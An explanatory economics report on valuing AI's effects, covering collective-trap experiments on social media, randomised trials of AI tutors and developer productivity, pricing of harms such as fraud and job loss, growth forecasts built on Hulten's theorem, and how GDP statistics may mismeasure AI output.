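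Write u(1, X) for a user's well-being, in dollars, when a share X of other people use the product, and u(0, X) for a non-user's. Set well-being in a world without the product to zero. For a free product:

Individual surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

Surplus from the product's existence = u(1, X)

Economists usually assume that a product has no effect on people who don't use it, so u(0, X) is zero and individual surplus equals the surplus from the product's existence. If u(0, X) is negative, individual surplus is too high by the size of the non-user's loss. A person is in a collective trap when individual surplus is positive but the surplus from the product's existence is negative. They would prefer that the product did not exist, but while it does, they are better off using it.

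The economists estimated both measures with American college students in the summer of 2023, using the kind of lottery described earlier for the parents' bids. Users first chose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for various sums, while other students kept theirs. They then made the same choice, this time assuming that the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to deactivate too. Finally, each student decided whether, if the researchers picked them to choose for everyone, they would leave things as they were or deactivate every participating student's account, including their own. Students who preferred deactivation without being paid for it then made further choices that showed how much money they would give up to get it.

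| Average for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if others leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Value of keeping the platform for everyone | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who would pay to switch it off for everyone | 60% | 46% |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the average TikTok user is $24 worse off than in a world without TikTok, but would be $79 worse off than in that world if they were the only one to leave. Each student is therefore better off staying, and a standard survey would record the $55 difference as a benefit.

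Counting non-users makes the total worse, since they would pay an average of $65 to switch TikTok off for four weeks. On a campus of 1,000 students where 66% use TikTok, the share among students who started the survey, the 340 non-users would together pay $22,100.

| | 660 users | 340 non-users | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard surplus | $36,300 | $0 | $36,300 |
| Surplus from TikTok's existence | −$15,840 | −$22,100 | −$37,940 |

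That is a loss of $38 a student. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the economists' policy brief, gives $43 because non-users made up nearly half of the final sample.

The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, whose median user valued keeping it at $10. The sample also leans towards discontented users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and 57% of the Instagram users who agreed would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 39% of those who refused. The answers are also not fully consistent. Only 33% of TikTok users said, when asked hypothetically, that they preferred a world without TikTok, although 60% would pay to switch it off on campus.

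The last step may introduce another distortion. The researchers promised to pay the other students whatever they required to leave, so a generous student might have chosen deactivation partly to get classmates some money. The researchers also ran the same experiment on map apps, where few people feel left out. Participants valued keeping the apps for everyone less than keeping only their own, but the value was still large and positive. So something other than fear of missing out probably explains part of the drop for social media, though not the change from positive to negative.

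The experiment did not cover chatbots. The parents bid more for a premium AI plan as more teenagers used AI, which may reflect a trap, but the tool could also have become more useful as it spread. A trap is easiest to imagine where people compete. Suppose ten students want three A grades, and a chatbot improves everyone's essays equally without teaching anyone anything. Each student might want $50 to give it up alone, because they could miss out on an A without it. A survey would record $500 of surplus. If all ten gave it up, the same three would get the A grades, and the students would lose only whatever time the chatbot had saved them.

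### What AI tutors did, and what students might have said

Education allows a more direct test of whether people misjudge AI tools, because an exam taken without AI measures learning separately from how helpful the tool felt. Researchers usually report the effect in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Randomised trials reported in 2026 had conflicting results.

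| Place | Students | What they had | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Gemini in teacher-led maths lessons | +0.26 SD in eight weeks |
| Tennessee | Below-grade-level pupils in 18 middle schools | Khan Academy with an optional AI tutor | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 undergraduates | Optional AI assistant on the course site | −0.37 SD in final grades |

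The Sierra Leone trial (Google, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026) gave the AI the most structured role. Teachers planned each lesson, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Google ran the trial on its own product but hired an outside organisation to write and administer the tests. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. Students who started out stronger gained more.

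*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the gains in Tennessee were about what Khan Academy practice produces without AI. The median student sent the AI tutor no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

The Maryland result is the most alarming and the hardest to interpret. According to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026), the provost wanted evidence before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave it to the classes of half of 30 instructors. Classes with access had grades 0.37 SD lower than other sections of the same course. Across all courses the gap was 0.29 SD, but that result is statistically weaker. Bartanen's *AI tutoring lowers student performance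 and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If the whole effect came through them, each would have lost about 2.5 SD, enough to take a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class. With so few instructors, a chance difference in how strictly they graded seems at least as likely an explanation. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant did harm. It also tells us little about AI tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers rather than supply them.

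Other trials suggest that the design of the tool matters a lot. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 SD, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial at the University of Nottingham in which 572 students studied Esperanto with or without ChatGPT. Access made no clear difference to exam scores, though students with access attempted fewer practice questions.

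If the researchers had asked students how much money they would accept to give up these tools, the answers would probably have matched the tools' effects on learning in some places and not in others. Teachers in Sierra Leone reported that students rushed to class and pressed for more time with Gemini, so a high valuation there would at least have had the same sign as the effect on learning. In Tennessee, most students would probably have given up the tutor for very little, and the test scores suggest they would have learned nearly as much without it. At Maryland, 85% of the students with access never opened the assistant and would presumably have given it up for a dollar, whatever was happening to their grades.

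Valuations would mislead most for the unrestricted version of GPT-4, because students could see that they were solving more problems but could not yet see how they would do on the exam. *Integrating AI Tutors in a Programming Course* (2024) reports that over 78% of students who used an AI tutor felt that it had helped them learn, but separates this figure from any real effect on results. A trial could cheaply check whether valuations mislead in this way by asking students during the term, and again after an exam without AI, what price they put on the tool.

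### Costs that fall on bystanders

Surveys that ask people to give up a product cannot measure harms that would remain if they did. If data centres raise a household's electricity bill, the household would not lower it by giving up its chatbot, so its valuation leaves out the increase. A pensioner who loses savings to a caller with a cloned voice may not use AI at all, and so would not be surveyed. A copywriter who has lost clients to chatbots might even report a high valuation, because finding new work now requires a chatbot.

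*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a less visible harm of this kind, in which a growing volume of AI-generated content clutters the market and makes buyers worse off. If buyers are sensitive enough to the clutter, cheaper AI lowers total welfare even though prices fall, and the buyers who care most about quality may leave the market. The model shows that this can happen, but measuring how sensitive real buyers are would require data.

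### Putting the harms in money

For deaths, an agency can use the value of a statistical life (VSL), as in the earlier example of the scan-reading system. For injuries, the Department of Transportation uses a fraction of the VSL that rises with severity. A minor injury counts as 0.3% of the VSL and a serious one as 10.5%, or about $1.5 million at the department's VSL of $14.2 million. An AI system expected to cause one death and ten serious injuries each year would do about $29 million of harm annually.

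For displaced workers, analysts compare earnings after the job loss with those of similar workers who kept their jobs. Suppose a worker earning $60,000 a year is unemployed for six months and then earns $48,000 a year for five years. The loss is $30,000 + (5 × $12,000), or $90,000 before discounting. An analyst would then subtract the value of the worker's idle time. At the $20.27 rate used earlier, 1,000 hours are worth $20,270, which leaves a loss of about $70,000. This loss belongs in the total even though employers and customers gain from lower costs, because users' valuations already include the money they no longer pay to people like the letter-writer. Leaving it out would overstate the net benefit.

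Estimates of the harm from higher electricity bills and fraud should separate out transfers, which are payments that move money from one person to another without using anything up. If data centres raise the bills of a million households by $5 a month, those households lose $60 million a year. Suppose $40 million of that goes to the owners of power stations as a higher price for the same electricity. The cost to society is then the other $20 million, which pays for new lines and fuel that the data centres' own bills don't cover. A regulator should report both the $20 million and the $60 million, because the households are still worse off by the full amount.

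Suppose a scammer takes $2,000 from a victim, who then spends ten hours, valued at $202.70, dealing with the bank. The loss is $2,202.70 if the agency ignores the scammer's gain and $202.70 if it counts that gain, which few people would want it to do. The agency also has to count spending on defence. If a bank spends $10 million a year to detect cloned voices and scammers still steal $4 million from its customers, AI voice fraud costs $14 million, less whatever the bank would have spent and customers would have lost without AI. Counting only the stolen money would understate the harm, especially when defence is expensive. A household's subscription to a fraud-monitoring service is also a cost of fraud, but it adds to GDP.

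Lost skill is harder to value. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which uses activity logs from the learning platform ALEKS, links generative AI to less time studying maths problems and less knowledge gained from them. Economists usually convert such losses into future earnings. If one standard deviation in test scores raised earnings by 10%, an assumption made only for illustration, the Tennessee gain of about 0.07 SD would be worth $350 a year on a $50,000 salary, if it lasted into adulthood. The programme costs about $15 a student each year. But estimates of how test scores affect earnings come from people who learned mathematics before software could do it for them. If employers come to pay less for skills that AI can replace, the measured loss shrinks, even if people can no longer tell when the software is wrong.

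There is no comparable method for valuing trust. An agency can add up what newsrooms and courts spend on checking whether recordings are real, but it has no spending to measure when someone stops believing genuine ones. A survey could ask people to put a price on general trust, but they have never had to buy it. In such cases, an agency does better to describe the harm next to the dollar total, with any available counts, than to invent a price.

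### What incident data can support

All of these methods multiply a count of harms, and that count is most reliable where the law requires companies to report. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Analysts can divide the crashes by miles driven and compare the rate with that of human drivers on similar roads. The Food and Drug Administration collects reports of deaths and serious injuries that may involve medical devices, including software.

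General-purpose AI has no equivalent. The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs, and the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rely largely on press coverage. Their counts may rise because harm has increased or because the press is covering more of it. Small losses, such as a landlord's $500 legal bill over a law that an AI system made up, rarely reach a newspaper. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center records what fraud victims say they lost, but victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI.

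An agency could add up the harms in these sources to get a minimum, but it could not estimate a rate from them, because nobody publishes how many chatbot sessions or calls using cloned voices took place. It also could not learn much from past incidents about a catastrophe that has not happened.

### The case for trusting users

Defenders of ordinary valuations reply that the evidence against those valuations is also biased. People who leave Facebook for an experiment know that they have left, and may report the improvement they think the researchers expect. They may also care about more than their mood. The people who deactivated Facebook knew less about the news afterwards, and someone could reasonably accept feeling a little worse to be better informed. Well-being scores are also hard to convert into money, because extra income raises reported happiness only slightly, so even small changes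 in happiness convert into implausibly large sums.

Regret is no more reliable a guide. In the collective trap experiment, a third of participants at some point rejected the valuation that their own choices implied, and 5% did so twice. Questions about whether a product should exist may also pick up general dissatisfaction. In a 2023 draft of the same paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves would prefer a world without them, and that 91% of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Either collective traps are very common, or such answers partly express annoyance at high prices and constant upgrades.

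New goods have often drawn similar worries, and past cases don't settle whether a new worry is mistaken. The US Senate held hearings in 1954 on whether comic books were turning children into delinquents, and few people now think they were. But the people who worried about cigarettes were right, even though smokers were willing to pay for them.

The incentivised choices are harder to dismiss than survey answers because students who wanted TikTok gone for everyone chose to give up money for it, even if they knew the researchers might never carry out their choice. The objections justify leaving the $172 billion figure for chatbots uncorrected until someone measures the correction for chatbots. A survey team could start at a single university, asking students what they would accept to give up AI tools alone and what they would accept, or pay, for the whole campus to give them up.

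## From time saved on tasks to national output

Users' valuations measure what people gain from AI in their own lives. At work, AI can also let a firm produce more with the same staff, and economists have run many experiments to measure how much more. For example, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems in the first month. National output would grow by much less than 14%, because customer support is a small part of the economy and the agents' employer still has to find a use for the time they save.

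### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to scale up such gains. His result concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. In an economy with competitive markets, a small cost saving in one activity raises TFP by the saving multiplied by the activity's size relative to GDP:

Gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

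Suppose a country produces $1,000 of output and spends $50 of it on bookkeeping. New software cuts the cost of the same bookkeeping by 20%, to $40. The country can use the $10 of labour and equipment this frees to make something else worth $10, so output rises by 1%, which is bookkeeping's 5% share of output multiplied by the 20% saving. This result assumes that the bookkeepers find other work worth as much as their old work. If they sit idle, output does not rise.

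Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. His calculation multiplies four numbers, which Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out as follows:

TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

Tasks that a language model could significantly speed up make up 19.9% of GDP. Using AI would be profitable for 23% of them, so the affected tasks come to 4.6% of GDP. On those tasks AI cuts labour costs by 27%, the average of a customer support study (14%) and a writing experiment (40%). Labour accounts for 57% of the cost, so total cost falls by 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a gain of 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Some summaries, such as *AI Economics* (2026), give 0.06.

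With GDP at $30 trillion, a gain of 0.7% is worth about $210 billion a year by the end of the decade. Adding that to the $172 billion consumer surplus from chatbots would count some gains twice, because the surplus already includes help with paid work.

### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with different numbers and got a gain almost ten times as large. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them one at a time.

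| Input replaced | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three | | | 6.8% |

The difference comes from all three inputs. The new values are 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5 times the old ones, and the formula multiplies them, so the result is 9.7 times as large.

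The largest change is in exposure and comes from a study of which human abilities AI can replicate, rather than which tasks it can speed up. By that measure, about 60% of American work is exposed to AI. Task-based estimates are near 19%, but they reflect what language models could do in 2023, and models have improved greatly since then.

The 23% is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated the share of tasks American firms could profitably automate at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. The same study estimated that the share would reach about 50% after ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fell by 50% a year. Baily, Byrne and colleagues calculate in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that the price of computing power on graphics chips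 fell by about 24% a year between 2007 and 2024, not counting improvements in the AI models. A share of 50% therefore looks cautious.

The case for a larger labour saving is less clear. Aghion and Bunel estimate a 40% saving by adding an experiment in which programmers finished 55.8% faster. Acemoglu left that experiment out because its task was so narrow. The programmers wrote a very basic web server, which is not much like most software work.

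Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by combining the lowest values in the literature and then the highest. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, estimated a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. According to *AI Economics*, that estimate uses the same framework with data on how people use Claude.

The formula also becomes less accurate as the savings grow, because it holds each task's share of the economy fixed. Customers who pay less for bookkeeping usually don't want ten times as much of it, so bookkeeping shrinks as a share of spending and further savings on it matter less. Economists call this drag the Baumol effect. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, measure how easily one task can stand in for another with an elasticity of substitution, which they set at 0.5. In a simplified version of their model, if AI cuts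 the cost of tasks making up 30% of the economy to a fraction c of its old level, output becomes

1 / (0.7 + 0.3√c)²

times as large. Halving the cost (c = 0.5) raises output by 20%. Halving it again adds 15%, and a third halving adds 11%. Even if AI did those tasks for nothing, output would only about double, because the other 70% of the work would still need doing. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, modelled 65 American industries in a framework that allows for the Baumol effect, and still projected gains of up to 0.9 points a year.

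### What the experiments measured

The customer support study used a firm's gradual introduction of an AI assistant to compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. The gain grew from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three months. In the writing experiment, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short tasks in 40% less time. Less experienced workers generally gained more than experienced ones in studies like these.

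The 14% measures extra output per hour, while the 40% measures time saved. Resolving 14% more problems an hour means spending 12% less time on each. Converting both results to time saved gives an average of 26% instead of 27%, which barely affects Acemoglu's result. The difference matters more for large gains, because a worker who takes 80% less time produces five times as much per hour, not 80% more.

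Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured sales instead of time in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*. Between September 2023 and June 2024, one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers tested generative AI in seven parts of its business. In each test, the retailer randomly chose which customers or products got the AI version, and the samples ranged from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

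A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%. Better handling of search queries and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2% to 3%, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Much of the difference arose because customers without the chatbot had no live help before buying, while those without the search tool already had a working machine-learning system. Across the four applications that raised sales, the gain was about $5 per customer a year. Customers bought more often but did not place larger orders, and they did not return more goods or leave worse ratings.

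If the retailer's sales rise by $5 but its suppliers would have sold $4 of those goods to other customers anyway, GDP can rise by at most $1. Some customers may have moved their spending from a rival shop, and Fang and colleagues note that competition could offset the gains if the whole industry adopted the same tools. They also can't separate the effect of better information from that of better persuasion. Two members of the team consulted for the retailer and one was its employee, but the randomisation makes the sales effects hard to dispute.

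### Developers who felt faster

All of these studies measured their outcomes directly. Many larger surveys instead ask workers how much time AI saves them, and a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed how wrong the answers can be. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each. The researchers then chose at random, with even odds, whether AI could be used on each task. When it was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

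In a randomized trial by Becker and colleagues, tasks took 19% longer when software developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown would be far from the speedup the developers believed they had seen. The developers chose their tasks before the random assignment, so writing longer code or splitting a job into pieces could not make AI look better. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

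A second trial supported the warning. It began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial worked 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits worked 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but the returning developers' estimate has changed by 37 points since the first trial.

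METR considers even the newer numbers unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged people too.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial records a saving of 5%, while the saving across all ten is 27.5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found signs of this variation in the experiment's data. The speedup was 6% overall but 12% on the tasks where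 developers had expected AI to help most.

A trial of this kind therefore becomes harder to run as the tools improve. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials that assign everyone the same tasks. Until these produce results, the evidence on the newest tools relies heavily on self-reports.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but put the increase in its value at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could check the public output of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The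 survey supports a gain of some size, but an agency that put the threefold figure into a growth formula would be treating an increase in speed as an equal increase in value.

### Whether saved time becomes output

Suppose an analyst spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing, and AI cuts the writing time by 40%. The analyst saves four hours, or 10% of the week. If the analyst fills those hours with equally useful work, output rises by about 11%. If the analyst goes home early, output stays the same, and the gain is four hours of leisure, which are worth $81 at the HHS rate but aren't counted in GDP. If the analyst spends the four hours correcting the AI's mistakes, there is no gain.

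In software, developers seem to spend some of the saved time reviewing and fixing code. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes records from the company Faros AI covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had each grown several times faster than output. These growth rates start from different bases, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the net benefit. If a developer writes 20% more code and a weekly review grows from one hour to two, the developer may still get more done overall.

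*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on overall profit. AI could still have produced gains, because firms that compete on price pass savings on to customers. Many firms have also barely started using AI. The Census Bureau found that about 17% of American firms used any AI in March 2026, and a Gallup poll in late 2025 found that 13% of workers used it daily.

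The number of finished pieces of work is also a poor guide. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what that implies for a researcher's total output. If a researcher spends a share β of their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model gives

Increase in total output = (increase in code)^β

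If coding takes up half of working time, writing eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as other code that does the same thing, useful code rises by a factor of only 4.4, and output by about 2.1. Kwa's best guess for output is about 2.5, though other METR staff disagree with it. On any of these estimates, output rises much less than the amount of code.

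### New tasks and new ideas

Hulten's theorem covers savings on tasks people already did. AI also makes some tasks worth doing for the first time, which nobody spent time on before. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The researcher would never have spent 20 hours on it. If the chart is worth as much as 90 minutes of ordinary work, the gain is half an hour, not 19 hours.

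Some new tasks are worth far more than that, and a formula based on old tasks misses them. *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* reports that Goldman Sachs economists accept much of Acemoglu's view that automating many exposed tasks is not yet cost-effective. They disagree with him about the future because, in their reading of history, growth from new technology has come mainly from workers moving to other jobs and people finding new things to produce. That is a fair description of past technologies, but it gives an agency no number to put in the formula, because nobody can list the new tasks in advance.

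AI's effect on research could matter most. Baily and colleagues compare three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, and then growth returned to its old rate, with output at a higher level. The electric dynamo kept growth higher for longer because factories went on finding new ways to use it. The microscope made research more productive, so its effects could keep building. They find signs that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Aghion and Bunel leave out this research effect, so they say that some will see their estimate as too pessimistic.

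AI's help with research may take time to show up in GDP. In Korinek and colleagues' model, it raises labour productivity (output per hour worked) by well under 1% by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario. The effect is small because experiments still need laboratories and time, and a one-off increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas slowly. They call this a lower bound because the model leaves out some of the ways better research could speed up automation.

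Researchers at AI companies face a similar limit, because their work also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which the pace of AI research is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. By that rule, a 2.8-fold increase in output speeds up research by about 1.8 times if computing power stays the same.

### How far apart the forecasters are

In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists a forecast of 2.8 points from the same year by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. A later projection by OECD economists, presented in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, depends mainly on how fast firms adopt AI.

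| Forecast | What it measures | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP growth | 0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth | 0.68 points a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues | TFP growth | Up to 0.9 points a year |
| SUERF, for countries such as the US | Labour productivity growth | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | GDP in 2030 | 1.6% higher |
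| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | GDP in 2030 | 8.3% higher |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | GDP in 2030 | 32% higher |

Forecasts of TFP and of labour productivity are not directly comparable. When TFP rises, firms also invest in more equipment, so output per hour rises by more than TFP. If capital grows in line with output, the gain in labour productivity is roughly the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, which is about 60%. Aghion and Bunel's TFP forecast of 0.68 points then implies a labour productivity gain of about 1.1 points, which is inside the OECD range.

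Cautious forecasters emphasise that most work does not involve tasks AI can do profitably, that the remaining human tasks limit the overall gain, and that firms take years to reorganise. Factories, for example, needed about thirty years to get large productivity gains from electricity. Optimists expect AI to become more capable and cheaper than it was in the experiments. Aghion and Bunel calculate that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matches the electricity wave of the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matches the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

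Forecasts of explosive growth rest on the stronger assumption that AI can replace people in nearly all work, including research and physical labour. The extra output then pays for more AI, which produces more output and ideas. The highest forecast cited in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) adds 30 percentage points to annual growth. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but they attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

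Cunningham has argued that disagreement about AI's abilities explains this spread. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking people to forecast the economy under the same three descriptions of AI progress. Their respondents between October 2025 and February 2026 included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. The median forecast in every group was for GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in the usual official and private medium-run forecasts. Even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of only 3.5%.

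Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run remained when they considered the same level of AI progress, so it was about how capable AI would affect the economy. But the descriptions of that progress were broad enough that one expert could read "most tasks" as 60% and another as 95%, in which case they would still be disagreeing about AI's abilities. Under the bottleneck formula, output would be about six times as large if AI made 60% of tasks free and, on paper, 400 times as large if it made 95% free.

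## Whether official statistics miss what AI produces

Economists can check these growth forecasts only against official statistics, which may leave out part of what AI produces. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now called the Solow paradox. People who say the same about AI may have any of four explanations in mind. GDP excludes free services by design. Price indices may miss improvements in quality, which makes real output look too small. Firms spend heavily on retraining and reorganisation that the statistics don't record as investment. Or AI may simply have added little to output so far. Only the faulty price indices and the unrecorded investment would be errors in the productivity figures.

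### Free services

Suppose an economy produces $100,000 of output in 1,000 hours of paid work, and a travel agency accounts for $1,000 and 10 hours of that. Everyone starts planning trips with a free chatbot, and the agency closes. Output falls to $99,000 and paid work to 990 hours, so labour productivity is still $100 an hour, even though travellers gain the $1,000 they used to pay the agency.

The large consumer surplus from free chatbots therefore does not show that official productivity figures are wrong. GDP can, however, capture the benefits of free chatbots used at work. If a bookkeeper uses one to serve 11 households instead of 10, GDP includes the eleventh household's fee even though nobody paid for the chatbot.

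### Price indices and better quality

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index called a deflator. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 to draw up a will, starts using AI, and cuts its price to $800. It still sells 100 wills a year, so its revenue falls from $100,000 to $80,000. If the deflator for legal services also falls by 20%, the firm's measured real output correctly stays the same. If the deflator misses the price cut, the firm appears to have produced 20% less. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, warn of this distortion in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue.

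Rising prices can also cause official statistics to miss what AI produces. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), notes that software prices have gone up, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If a program's price rises from $30 to $36 a month because it now includes an assistant worth $6 to its users, they are getting 20% more software. But if a price index treats the extra $6 as inflation, measured output doesn't increase.

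The price of AI itself is the extreme case. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which leaves about one-thirteenth of the original cost after a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a PhD-level science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

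Suppose an AI company sells 100 million answers at one cent each, for $1 million. A year later an equally good answer costs a thirteenth of a cent, and customers still spend $1 million, which now buys 1.3 billion answers. Real output rises 13-fold if statisticians use an accurate deflator, but doesn't rise at all if the deflator follows the price of a monthly subscription that stays the same.

The effect of such an error on GDP depends on how much people spend on AI. For a product whose share of total spending stays steady,

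Contribution to annual growth ≈ share of GDP × ln(growth factor of its quantity)

The calculation uses a logarithm because statisticians keep updating the prices they use as weights, so each extra unit counts for less as the product gets cheaper. If American households spent $10 billion a year on AI subscriptions, that would be about 0.033% of GDP. A 13-fold rise in quantity, which has a natural logarithm of about 2.56, would then add 0.033% × 2.56, or 0.09 percentage points, to growth. If official statistics missed all of it, a measured growth rate of 2% would hardly change.

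The 13-fold figure also probably overstates how much cheaper AI has become for the average customer, because it tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Many customers instead move on to better models that cost as much as their old ones did. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best models has been rising. Haskel (2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI services fell by only 30%, which would cut the contribution of the same $10 billion to about 0.01 points.

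When statisticians mismeasure the price of AI that businesses buy, the error largely cancels out in total GDP. If they underestimate how much AI a law firm gets for its money, they understate the AI company's output and overstate the law firm's value added by the same amount. The accuracy of GDP then depends on whether they correctly measure the price of what the law firm sells, such as a will.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, get much larger numbers by treating the AI sector as a single unit. They estimate that its output was about $250 billion in 2025 and, adjusted for quality, was growing by roughly 2,600% a year. The growth comes from more data centres, more efficient chips and, most of all, better algorithms. Under the formula above, a sector with 0.83% of GDP and a 27-fold rise in quantity would add about 2.7 points a year, more than doubling recorded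 growth. But their measure tracks how much computing the sector does and how efficiently, which can grow far faster than its usefulness. A person who asks a chatbot five easy questions a day gains little from being able to get 65 answers for the same money.

### Unrecorded investment and the J-curve

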